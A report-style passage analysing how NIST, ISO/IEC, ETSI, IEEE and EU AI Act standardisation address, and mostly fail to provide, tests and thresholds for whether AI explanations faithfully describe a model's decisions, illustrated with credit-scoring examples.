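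The NIST report by Phillips and colleagues cites research showing that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still mislead people. For example, if applicants' incomes closely track their postcodes, a simple model based on income could match nearly every decision of a lender's model that uses postcodes, while wrongly suggesting that the lender's model relies on income. The report also warns that a developer can hide bias by wrapping a biased classifier in a program that behaves differently on the slightly altered inputs that explanation tools use. Hsia and colleagues used much the same method two years later to inflate comprehensiveness.

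Researchers can test more directly whether an explanation is meaningful by showing people an input and an explanation, asking them to predict the system's output, and recording their accuracy and speed. But in one experiment that Phillips and colleagues describe, people predicted a model's outputs better when they had less information about it, perhaps because the extra detail overloaded them. A test of understanding could therefore favour an explanation that leaves out part of the mechanism.

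Because audiences need different amounts of detail, Phillips and colleagues allow accuracy metrics to vary, noting that they "may not be universal or absolute". Shanklin and colleagues later made a related argument, that the meaning of faithfulness has to depend partly on context. But Phillips and colleagues do not explain how to choose a metric for a given context. For knowledge limits, they found so little research that they did not discuss evaluation.

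*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* suggests human performance as a baseline for explainable AI, and people do badly on explanation accuracy. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. The researchers knew what each participant had chosen, so they could identify false explanations, which makes the experiments a known-answer test for people.

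### Explanation and interpretation

Five months before the principles appeared, another NIST report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), distinguished two words that many AI researchers use interchangeably. It used *explanation* for an account of the mechanism that produced an output, and *interpretation* for what the output means to someone who has to make a decision. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, for example, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

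The explanation and the interpretation need different tests. Faithfulness is a property of the explanation, so an engineer can test for it by checking the explanation against the car's software and sensors. To test the interpretation, a researcher would see whether drivers understand that they should visit a mechanic. Drivers can understand this without knowing why the light came on.

NIST's later *AI RMF 1.0* keeps the distinction. It defines explainability as an account of how a system made a decision, and interpretability as an account of why it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. Current researchers use the terms differently. They call the study of circuits and features "mechanistic interpretability", but NIST would class that work as explainability. A contract that required an "interpretable" system in NIST's sense would therefore not require a circuit or any other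 account of the mechanism.

*Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) later described a study meant to provide psychometric evaluations of both qualities. Psychometric methods measure people's responses, so they are better suited to testing whether users understand an explanation than to testing whether it is true.

### What the risk framework leaves to the user

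NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Its core lists outcomes in four groups: govern, map, measure and manage. Item 2.9 of the "Measure" group in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) begins, "The AI model is explained, validated, and documented", and adds that organisations should interpret the system's output in context.

The word "validated" applies to the model, not to the explanation. The item contains no interpretability metric, so a lender could validate its model by showing that it predicts defaults well, explain the model with an attribution method that nobody has checked, and still satisfy the item as written.

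Other, more relevant items call for organisations to document construct validation (checking that a measurement captures the intended concept) and to evaluate how well their metrics work. But each organisation chooses its own metrics, and it may document that a characteristic "will not – or cannot – be measured". A lender that decided it could not measure faithfulness would be following the framework if it documented that decision.

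The framework has an online playbook of suggested actions. Its measurement page, NIST's *Measure*, advises organisations to define acceptable limits for performance, justify whatever they do not measure, and record the metrics they considered but did not use. Such a record would help expose a company that reported only its most favourable attribution score. But the playbook is also voluntary, and two lenders could follow this advice carefully and still choose different metrics and limits. NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the playbook afterwards.

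### A list of metrics without endorsement

NIST planned to develop "a metrologist's guide to AI systems" for measurement specialists, according to its explainability page, *AI Research* (2020). The page is now marked as no longer updated and lists no such guide, so it is unclear whether NIST abandoned the guide or published it elsewhere under another name. NIST said the guide's purpose was to sort out the field's tangled terminology, so it might not have contained a test method.

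NIST does now host an AI Metrology Center, an online collection of metrics and measurement methods. It lists 15 entries under "Interpretability & Explanation Evaluation":

| What the entries measure | Entries |
|---|---|
| Whether an attribution predicts changes in the output | Infidelity |
| Whether an explanation finds the features that a known model uses | Feature recall, mean recall |
| How similar two explanations are, for example before and after a change to the model | Explanation correlation, structural similarity index |
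| How much explanations vary between similar inputs | Average sensitivity, maximum sensitivity |
| Whether the highlighted features look relevant | Sanity check success |
| How far a counterfactual ("you would have qualified with a higher income") is from the original input | Median absolute deviation |
| How simple the model or explanation is | Decision set cardinality, coverage and overlap; rule length; number of coefficients; feature importance entropy |

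The collection contains interpretability metrics, but NIST states that listing a metric does not mean NIST has endorsed it, validated it, or found it suitable. Anyone can propose a new entry by submitting a short file for public review.

The entries are too brief to serve as test methods. The infidelity entry defines the score as the expected difference between the predicted and actual changes in the output, which omits the squaring in the original formula. Suppose an attribution predicts a fall in the output that is 0.2 too large for half of the changes to the input and 0.2 too small for the other half. Taken literally, NIST's definition gives it a perfect score of 0 because the errors cancel out, while the original formula gives 0.04. The entry also does not specify which changes to make to the input, although that choice can determine which explanation scores best. Feature recall is the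 share of a known model's features that an explanation recovers, so an explanation that listed every available feature would score 100%.

A faithful explanation could fail the "sanity check" entry, which covers whether the highlighted features are logically relevant, for example whether they are in the foreground or background of a photograph. Broniatowski reproduces a case in which a classifier mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow behind it. An explanation that highlights the snow would fail the check even though it is right about the model, while an incorrect explanation that highlights the dog's face would pass.

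None of the 15 interpretability entries gives a threshold, but the entry for demographic parity, a fairness metric that compares how often different groups receive a favourable outcome, includes a common threshold of 0.8. The interpretability entries include nothing designed for circuits or sparse autoencoders. They cite no research newer than 2020, while entries on some other subjects cite work from 2025 and 2026.

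NIST also put draft documentation templates out for comment until 16 September 2026. A template can include a place to report a faithfulness score, but reporting the score does not make it valid.

### Interpretability research under DARPA

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a programme to advance interpretability, AI control and robustness against attack. It put DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, in charge, working with the National Science Foundation and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The plan's description of the programme includes no metric. The resulting programme, AI Forge, offers university researchers access to the computing power and models needed to study frontier AI.

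DARPA's *AI Forge*, a report from June 2026, sets out the research problems. It draws on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. On interpretability, DARPA wants researchers to develop:

- causal methods that identify which internal mechanisms produce a decision and let operators predict what the model will do
- ways to trace failures that develop over many steps, without access to the model's internals
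- automated explanations for different users, with continuous checks that they are true
- methods for following an AI agent's goals, plans and use of tools
- ways to evaluate AI-generated science, even where the AI surpasses human experts

DARPA calls for "rigorous, mission-relevant benchmarks" and warns that automated explanations could become "fluent but unfaithful narratives". This is a clearer demand for measurement than anything in the risk framework, but the report's interpretability section specifies no benchmark, metric or pass mark.

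The emphasis on prediction suggests one possible test, in which operators predict a model's behaviour with and without an explanation, and an evaluator then runs the model to see whether the explanation helped. Karvonen and colleagues did something similar with AI auditors, and none of the tools they tried improved the predictions. A tool could pass such a test without correctly describing the model's mechanism. That may not matter to an operator who only needs to know when a system will fail, but it would matter to a lender explaining why it refused a loan.

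### Neglect or restraint

The case that NIST neglected interpretability is fairly strong. Phillips and colleagues presented their 2021 principles as a roadmap for future measurement. Five years later, NIST's interpretability metrics still come from research that was available in 2021, and its explainability page is no longer maintained. NIST does much more in some other fields, such as face recognition, where it runs its own tests on standardised data that developers cannot see.

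NIST's defenders can argue that it was right not to standardise an immature science. Testers of face recognition can know which photographs show the same person, but nobody has correct explanations of ordinary models to test against. A standard written in 2021 would also probably have adopted one of the attribution metrics from the survey. Wang and colleagues had not yet published their circuit, and Hsia and colleagues had not yet shown how easily a company could inflate its score. With an official threshold, companies could have had wrong explanations certified.

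This is a good argument against setting a pass mark, but not against the measurement work that would have to come first. NIST could build models with known mechanisms, keep them unpublished, and report how often each method finds the mechanism and how often it reports one that is not there. It could also ask several laboratories to score the same explanations using the same written procedure, and publish how much their scores differ. Neither project requires anyone to decide how faithful an explanation must be. A committee could use the results to reject methods that fail even on simple models.

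## ISO/IEC TS 6254 and the specifications from ETSI and IEEE

ISO/IEC and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) each published a technical specification for explanations in 2025. NIST has not written one. IEEE, an international association of engineers, published a guide in 2024 and is working on a standard that would define when a system counts as explainable. ETSI's document has the clearest requirements, but they cover documentation, logs and the system's accuracy, so a company could meet all of them and still give its customers false explanations.

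### Guidance and a list of methods

The ISO/IEC project began in February 2021, according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC CD TS 6254*. Its early description gave the overall goal of explainability as improving the trustworthiness of AI systems. In TS 6254, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in September 2025, the goal is to *evaluate* their trustworthiness. True explanations matter more under the new wording, because someone who evaluates a lender's model from a false explanation may approve a model they should have rejected.

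TS 6254 nevertheless leaves most of the choices to its readers. It describes methods that "can be used" to meet people's objectives, and its introduction offers "practical guidance" and a "non-exhaustive taxonomy and list of approaches". Companies can use other methods without breaking a rule, and using a listed method does not show that their explanations are true.

The document has four main parts and an annex on limitations:

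- *Stakeholders' objectives* covers what different people want from an explanation, including developers, auditors, regulators and the people a decision affects.
- *Life cycle* follows explainability from a system's inception to its retirement.
- *Taxonomy* classifies explanations by properties such as their form, their depth and the expertise of their audience.
- *Methods* is a catalogue of about 24 pages, with headings for ablation, error analysis, post hoc explanations and models that people can read directly.
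- *Concerns and limitations* is an annex of about four pages.

The taxonomy lists completeness under "properties of explanation needs", next to the expertise of the audience. This placement suggests that completeness is a quality some users need more of than others, rather than a score like those researchers calculate for circuits and attribution graphs. No heading in the catalogue mentions circuits or sparse autoencoders.

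The annex deals largely with how people receive explanations. In ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft, its headings include confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion, information overload, and security and privacy. These are real dangers, and excessive persuasion is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's worry that people mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. But no heading specifically covers explanations that misdescribe the model.

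One online shop displays a "Get Certified" panel beside ISO/IEC TS 6254 and invites buyers to contact certification bodies "for this standard". The specification is a list of options, which a product cannot pass or fail, so the panel is probably generic advertising.

### Two definitions of explainability

ISO/IEC's general AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022), came out three years before TS 6254 and defines an explainable system as one that can express the important factors influencing its results in a way that people understand. TS 6254 instead defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour".

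The new definition is usefully broader because it does not require the system to express anything. It can therefore cover an outside researcher's analysis of what a model does. It also makes explainability depend on the audience, so a circuit diagram might make a model explainable to its developers but not to a rejected loan applicant.

The older definition, however, is stricter about faithfulness, because it covers only factors that influence the result. TS 6254 refers to "reasons", which can be either a *rationale* or a *justification*. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, "without assumption on the set of causes" that actually affected it. An explanation presents either one in a form that people can understand.

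Suppose a lender's policy is to refuse anyone with an income below €20,000. Its model refuses an applicant who earns €18,000, but it does so based on the applicant's postcode and ignores income. The statement "Your income is below €20,000" is a justification because it is enough to support the refusal, so it counts as an explanation under TS 6254 even though it is a false account of how the model reached its decision. It would not meet Regulation B's requirement for the factors that the creditor "actually considered or scored".

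The distinction could still help an assessor. If a provider had to state whether each explanation is a rationale or a justification, it could not present a justification as a rationale. The assessor would then need a way to test the provider's claim, and the definitions do not provide one.

The small model with three features shows why this is difficult. Its score is 0.9 with A, B and C present. Suppose it approves any application that scores at least 0.5. A alone gives 0.6, so A is a justification for approval. To be a rationale, A must also have affected the decision. If the assessor tests this by removing A, the score stays at 0.9 and A appears to have had no effect. Removing only B gives the same result, and removing only C lowers the score to 0.6, which is still enough for approval. By this test, none of the three features affected the decision, although the model would not have approved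 the application if all three had been absent. An assessor who used a different test could call all three a rationale.

Both definitions are still in use. TS 6254 cites ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 vocabulary, as a document needed to apply it, but replaces the vocabulary's definition of explainability. Europe has adopted the vocabulary, and ETSI's specification quotes the older definition. Two amendments to the vocabulary are under way, one on generative AI. Their titles do not indicate whether ISO/IEC will reconcile the two definitions.

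### Comprehension before faithfulness

TS 6254 uses the word "faithfulness" when it discusses what different people need from an explanation. A developer who wants to fix a system benefits from an explanation of its inner workings, while a loan applicant gets more from an explanation of things they can understand and control. When several paths lead from the input to the decision, the explanation can pick out those the applicant could change. Such an explanation, according to TS 6254, "can optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness" to the system's inner workings.

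The advice to favour control over faithfulness does not say how much faithfulness an explanation can give up. If both a low income and a short credit history counted against an applicant, a notice could sensibly concentrate on the one that the applicant can change sooner. Everything in the notice would be true, though incomplete. But a notice would also follow the advice if it named a factor that the applicant could easily change but that had almost no influence on the decision.

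The trade-off is harder to defend for some of the document's other examples, such as a judge who wants to know how far to rely on a risk score in a particular bail case. An explanation that is easy to follow but wrong about the score could lead the judge to rely on the score too much and keep someone in jail.

TS 6254 defines 30 terms, and faithfulness is not one of them. The closest is *behavioural accuracy*, the match between the outcomes to which an explanation leads and the decisions that the system actually makes. The definition has no formula, but one way to measure the match would be

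behavioural accuracy = cases where the explanation leads to the system's decision ÷ all cases tested

Phillips and colleagues warned in a NIST report that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still mislead. For example, an explanation based on income might match 960 of 1,000 decisions by a model that uses only postcodes, giving it a behavioural accuracy of 96%. The assessor could expose the error by testing applicants with low incomes and favourable postcodes, but the definition of behavioural accuracy does not specify which cases to include.

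The other related term is *simulatability*, which is people's ability to use the information to work out the system's output in their heads. This also depends on the audience. A rule with two conditions is easier to apply than one with twenty, even if the model uses all twenty.

### The clause on evaluation

A metric would most naturally appear in clause 7.4.2, "Evaluation of the explainability component", which the table of contents places on pages 11 to 13. The free sample ends in clause 6, and the full document costs 204 Swiss francs on ISO/IEC's product page. The public part of TS 6254, including the clause's title, does not show whether the clause recommends a metric or a threshold.

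If the clause does contain a test, researchers do not seem to have adopted it as the common one. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of systems that explain their own adaptations, found no unified standard for evaluating explanations nine months after TS 6254 came out. Research teams still chose metrics based on the context and on what they considered useful. This evidence is only indirect, since a review of research papers can easily miss a document that readers have to buy.

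### ETSI's requirements

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), numbered TS 104 224, is free to read. It prefers "explicability" to "explainability", on the grounds that "explainability" is not a commonly accepted word in British English. It roughly summarises the idea as "show your working".

In ETSI documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The main requirements are:

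- *Documentation.* The provider has to describe the purpose of the system, where its data comes from, what each data source is for, and who is liable for correcting errors.
- *Logging.* The documentation has to identify which events the system logs, and each record has to show what triggered the event.
- *Accuracy.* The designer has to publish the system's expected accuracy, the measure used and the level that the system is to meet.

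ETSI illustrates the documentation with a camera that recognises cats, dogs, foxes and badgers in a garden at night. A layperson should be able to understand what the camera is for and what its training images contributed, and could test the camera by walking a dog past it. This would show whether the camera recognises dogs, but not how.

Logs have a similar limit. ETSI recommends that each record include the time, the software versions, the hardware and the data involved. A lender's log could show that a particular version of its model refused an application at 14:05 and what information the model received, but not whether the refusal was due to the applicant's income or postcode.

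The documentation can reveal bias that a designer intended, if the designer records it honestly. ETSI gives the example of a recruitment system built to filter candidates by a personal characteristic, and expects its requirements to identify the filter. But a model can also learn such a filter from past hiring decisions without anyone intending it. The documentation might then describe the data accurately and still omit the filter, because nobody at the company knew about it.

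These requirements are still useful for testing explanations later. To check a reason a lender gave last year, an auditor needs the same version of the model and the same input, which good logs would identify. The auditor could then alter the input to see whether the stated reason affected the decision. An assessor can also verify documentation and logs without waiting for researchers to agree on a measure of faithfulness.

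### Five dogs out of eight

For accuracy, ETSI recommends *precision* and *recall*, and explains them with a picture of twelve dogs and ten cats. A system labels eight of the animals as dogs:

| | Dogs | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as dogs | 5 | 3 |
| Not labelled as dogs | 7 | 7 |

precision = 5 ÷ (5 + 3) = 5/8, or 62.5%

recall = 5 ÷ (5 + 7) = 5/12, or about 42%

Precision is the share of the system's "dog" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the dogs that it finds. Both compare the system's answers with the animals in the picture, so neither measures an explanation.

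Two systems could label all 22 animals identically, one relying on the shape of the ears and the other on whether the animal is wearing a lead. If both gave "shape of the ears" as their reason, the explanation would be true only for the first. Precision, recall and any other measure calculated only from these labels would be the same for both systems, so they couldn't show which explanation is true.

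The same formulas could score an explanation if the tester knew the model's mechanism. If a model used four features and an explanation named five, three of them correct, the explanation's precision would be 3/5 and its recall 3/4. ETSI notes that both measures are reliable only against a known input, which here means that someone has counted the dogs. The equivalent for explanations is a model with a known mechanism, like those in InterpBench.

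ETSI sets no minimum for precision or recall. The provider chooses the measure and the level, so a system with the figures in the example could comply if the provider published them as its target.

### Explanation methods in less than a page

ETSI's 23-page specification covers explainable AI methods in less than a page. It mentions probabilistic methods for structured data and, for images, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit for an output back through the network to the input. It also notes that such methods have uncovered spurious patterns that models had learned from their training data. This part sets no requirements, so a provider need not use any explanation method or test the results of one it does use. The optional template for documenting a running system has entries for logged events and performance targets, but none for the reasons behind a decision.

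An annex on trust has the same gap. ETSI divides trust in a system into separate "trust associations", such as trust in its data sources and trust in its learning process, and combines them:

trust value of the system = sum of the trust values of its associations

It leaves the metrics for these values "for further study", so an assessor has a formula for adding the values up but no way to obtain them.

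### A guide and an unfinished standard from IEEE

The IEEE board approved its guide, IEEE 2894, in February 2024. IEEE (2024) describes it as a "technological blueprint" that covers the definition of explainable AI (XAI), the types of methods and where each applies, and "performance evaluation of XAI". An IEEE guide suggests approaches rather than setting mandatory requirements.

The stated scope of IEEE's *Draft Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes it less likely that the part on performance contains the missing faithfulness metric. The scope includes "measurable solutions to evaluate AI systems in terms of explainability", but the guide's examples are availability, resiliency, accuracy, safety, security and privacy, which are all qualities of the AI system. A lender's model could do well on all six while the lender gave applicants the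 wrong reasons. The guide may discuss faithfulness elsewhere, but neither its abstract nor the scope of the draft names a metric for it.

IEEE's other, more ambitious project, P2976, is meant to set "mandatory and optional requirements" that a system must satisfy to "be recognized as explainable", either partially or fully. IEEE's *Standard for XAI* (2021), the original authorisation, justified the project on the grounds that many products were claimed to be explainable but no standard gave a way to classify them. It gave planned dates of January 2024 for a ballot on the draft and July 2024 for final submission.

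The project missed those dates. In November 2025, IEEE approved a modified version of the project, which continues under a new title, *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). An IEEE committee recommended extending it to the end of 2027. The new title emphasises requirements and classification instead of "clarity and interoperability", and the scope no longer includes a machine-readable format for the requirements.

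P2976 could produce the closest thing to a pass mark, but the project description does not specify the requirements. IEEE could reserve the "fully explainable" class for models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. The model would then be its own explanation, so the explanation's faithfulness would not be in doubt. This restriction would be easy to defend but would exclude every large language model.

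Models with separate explanations, such as attributions or circuits, would probably have to go in the "partially explainable" class. If the class required only a reason for each output, systems that gave false reasons would qualify. If the reasons had to be true, IEEE would need a test of faithfulness and a threshold for passing it, and would face the unresolved disagreements between metrics.

### The documents compared

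| | ISO/IEC TS 6254 | ETSI TS 104 224 | IEEE 2894 | IEEE P2976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Published 2025 | Published 2025 | Published 2024 | In development |
| What it defines | Explainability, rationale, justification, behavioural accuracy | Explicability and transparency | Explainable AI and its types of method | Partially and fully explainable systems |
| Sets requirements? | Describes itself as guidance | Yes, for documentation, logging and published accuracy | No, it is a guide | Planned |
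| Names a metric for explanations? | Defines behavioural accuracy without a formula; clause 7.4.2 is not in the free preview | No; precision and recall measure the system | None in the public abstract | Not stated in the project description |
| Sets a threshold for explanations? | None in the free preview | No | None in the public abstract | Not stated in the project description |
| Covers model internals? | Yes, as one kind of explanation, mainly for developers | Asks for data flows and processing steps, but no account of what the model learned | Not stated in the public abstract | Not stated in the project description |

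A lender could follow all three published documents by choosing an attribution method from TS 6254, documenting its data and accuracy as ETSI requires, and using IEEE's guide to organise the work. Its assessor could confirm that the documentation was complete and the published accuracy correct. ETSI would not require the assessor to check whether an explanation such as "low income" correctly identified why the model refused an applicant.

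### Measurement projects at ISO/IEC

The ISO/IEC committee for AI has many other projects, but in June 2026 its project list on ISO's website had no title about measuring or evaluating explanations. TS 6254 was the only entry with "explainability" in its title.

The committee has published measurement documents on other subjects, including documents on assessing classification performance, measuring data quality, and assessing the robustness of neural networks with formal mathematics. Its projects include evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems, quantifying uncertainty, and assessing reliability and resilience. Some of these subjects are easier to measure than explanations. A tester can compare a classifier's answers with correct labels, or change an input slightly and check whether the output stays the same.

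Three projects could still cover explanations. One revises ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI systems, and another concerns verification and validation. The third, ISO/IEC 25058, began in July 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 25058* (2025), a project listing from the German standards body DIN. Its title, "measurement and guidance for quality evaluation", adds measurement to the "guidance for quality evaluation" offered by the existing document of that number. The project could therefore plausibly include a metric of explanation quality, although neither the title nor the listing mentions explanations.

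## The EU AI Act and the European standards meant to support it

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows an officially cited standard is presumed to comply with the law, which gives such a standard more force than documents from ISO/IEC, ETSI and IEEE have on their own. The Act requires companies to help people interpret AI systems and to explain some decisions, but it has no test of whether an explanation is faithful. A standard could supply that test, but the relevant drafts are more than a year late, and none of the tables of contents published so far has a heading for one.

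### What the Act requires

The relevant duties in the Act apply to *high-risk* systems. These include safety components of regulated products covered by Annex I and systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system, from the *deployer*, which uses it. If a bank buys a credit model from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

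| Provision | Duty |
|---|---|
| Article 13 | The provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately |
| Article 14(4)(c) | The provider must enable the people who oversee the system to interpret its output correctly, for example with the available interpretation tools |
| Article 86 | The deployer must give people affected by certain decisions "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |
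| Annex IV, point 2(b) | The technical file must describe the system's general logic, its key design choices, what it optimises for and the relevance of its parameters |
| Annex IV, point 2(e) | The technical file must assess the human oversight measures needed, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs |

Articles 13 and 14 concern interpreting outputs, which NIST distinguishes from explaining them. Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant a score of 540. The manual might state that one in five applicants with that score defaults, and that scores are unreliable for people under 21. A loan officer could then interpret the score correctly without knowing why the model produced it. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe the system's capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider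 whose system has no such capabilities has nothing to describe.

*Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German engineering association VDE, treats explainability as supporting the transparency that Article 13 requires. It defines explainability as the "level of understanding how the AI-based system came up with a given result", wording taken from an ISO/IEC report on software testing. This definition differs from those in the ISO/IEC AI vocabulary and TS 6254, but it too describes what people understand without providing a way to check that they have understood correctly.

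Article 86 is the closest the Act comes to a duty to explain. A bank might tell a rejected loan applicant, "Our model gave you a score of 540, and we refuse anyone below 600." That describes the model's role and arguably the main element of the decision, but not the reasons for the score. If the bank adds that a low income reduced the score, the Act provides no method for checking the claim. The American rules on credit notices state more explicitly that the reasons given must be the real ones.

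One can still argue that the Act prohibits false explanations. An explanation that names a factor the model did not use is hardly "meaningful", and an officer who relies on it cannot interpret the output "correctly". Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to be correct. This is probably the better reading, but an authority that adopted it would have to prove that a particular explanation was false. The bank's expert could defend the explanation with one published metric while the authority's expert attacked it with another. The technical file has the same weakness. Mahale found that defensible analyses of the same model could produce contradictory statements for the file.

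### When the duties apply

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most of these duties. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

- The rules for Annex III uses, such as credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027.
- The rules for AI in products covered by Annex I apply from 2 August 2028.

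These are delays of 16 and 12 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists late standards among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

The parliamentary briefing gives no separate date for Article 86. The Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 might govern it, because the article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems. But the right covers only decisions based on Annex III systems, and the rules for those systems do not start until December 2027. An applicant refused credit before then may have to argue that the right already applies. VDE notes that EU data protection law may already entitle the applicant to some information about an automated decision.

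### How a standard would fill the gap

A harmonised standard for the Act goes through six steps:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that identifies the legal requirements to cover.
2. A technical committee writes a draft. For AI this is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up jointly in 2021. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not take part in the drafting.
3. The draft goes to *public enquiry*, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote. Approval requires enough members in favour and enough votes weighted by population.
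4. The committee revises the draft, and the national bodies hold a final *formal vote*.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity begins only then.

A standard could define a procedure for meeting the requirement to "interpret the output". It might require the provider of a credit model to test its explanations with a named metric on a set number of applications and reach a minimum score. An annex would link that clause to Articles 13 and 14. A provider that passed would be presumed to comply with the linked requirements, and an authority that doubted the explanations would have to show that they were inadequate. A bad metric would therefore do more harm here than in a research paper, because a provider with poor explanations could score well and gain this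 legal presumption.

Leaving the test out could also do harm. If a cited standard covered all of Article 13 but required no check on explanations, a provider could follow it exactly, give deployers false explanations and still be presumed to comply with the Article. The Commission could prevent this by refusing to cite the standard.

The European Commission's page on AI standards lists the ten subjects its request covers, including logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Explainability is not one of them, so a requirement for explanations would most naturally belong under transparency or human oversight.

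### Delays and a shortened procedure

The Commission made its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research.

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the standards by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would complete six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its public enquiry could skip the formal vote.

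Two weeks earlier, the boards had also stopped registering new projects outside the Commission's request. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that this pause will last until the requested standards have completed their enquiries. Anyone who wanted to start a separate European standard for testing explanations would have to wait unless the Commission requested it.

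According to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), an article by the law firm CMS, several committee members objected that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The accelerated drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, so they included the standard most likely to cover explanations.

CEN-CENELEC replied that each draft would still go to its working group for comment and then to public enquiry. This is a fair answer to the charge of secrecy, but skipping the formal vote means that comments on a draft that passes its enquiry go into the next version of the standard, not the one about to come out. If a reviewer pointed out that a draft had no test for explanations, companies could be using the standard before the committee dealt with the comment. A slower procedure, though, would not have given the drafters a validated metric to adopt.

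National bodies can still reject a draft at the enquiry stage, as they did with prEN 18286, the draft on quality management, in an enquiry that closed in January 2026. They sent 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The revised standard came out later that year. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, already listed it as published in July, while European Parliament Research gives October. It was the only requested standard that the parliamentary briefing reported as finished.

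Outsiders have trouble following this work because drafts are confidential. In September 2025 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in AI standards. A civil society organisation had complained about how little the standards bodies are required to disclose. The European Ombudsman announced the result on 27 November 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

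### Where transparency went

The trustworthiness standard is prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). JTC 21 first planned two parts, with logging, transparency and human oversight together in Part 1, but later split these topics up. National bodies updated their catalogues at different times, so their listings contradict one another. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), records an intermediate plan.

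| Listing | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETUC, February 2026 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Accuracy and robustness | None |
| ISS, March 2026 | Not in this entry | Not in this entry | Transparency and human oversight |
| Portail Qualité, July 2026 | Logging | Transparency | Human oversight |

The July numbering is current. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists transparency as the subject of Part 2, and the German and British drafts of Part 3 cover only human oversight. Older entries that list Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", including one from DIN, are out of date.

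The three parts have reached different stages:

- *Part 1, Logging,* went to enquiry on 28 May 2026. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry with a free sample of the draft, forecasts publication on 30 May 2027.
- *Part 2, Transparency,* was still a draft on 3 November 2026, when VDE described it. Neither VDE's article nor StandICT.eu's entry gives an enquiry date.
- *Part 3, Human oversight,* went to enquiry in the summer. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is dated 30 July, and DIN took comments in Germany from 7 August to 7 October.

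Part 1 is therefore likely to miss the late-2026 target, and Part 2 appears to be further behind. The forecast for Part 1 allows about a year between enquiry and publication. If Part 2 entered enquiry at the end of 2026 and took as long, it would be published around the time the credit-scoring duties begin, and the Commission would still have to review it.

### What the published parts of the drafts cover

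The sample of the logging draft includes its full contents list, its definitions and the start of its requirements. No heading mentions explanations or their interpretation. The draft requires a system to automatically record events such as changes in sensor readings, prediction accuracy, security status and data quality.

Under its definition of *traceability*, an authority should be able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Like the logs in ETSI's specification, these would show which model produced a decision but not why. If a harm is irreversible, the provider must ensure that the logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

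The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the human oversight draft does have a clause on the subject, clause 5.6, "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools". Its two subclauses cover support for the people assigned to oversee the system and training material for them. The clause starts on page 21 and the next one on page 22, so it is unlikely to contain a detailed test method. The headings do not show whether the clause requires the tools to be accurate.

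The heading just before it is "Testing for automation bias", so the draft seems to include a test of whether overseers trust a machine too readily. No heading mentions a test of the tool they use. A loan officer might do well on a test for automation bias by rejecting scores with strange explanations, and still accept a wrong score whose explanation was plausible but false.

The transparency draft is the most likely place for a requirement on explanations, because it covers the same subject as Article 13. The draft's public abstract lists "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for transparency of AI systems" and does not mention explanations.

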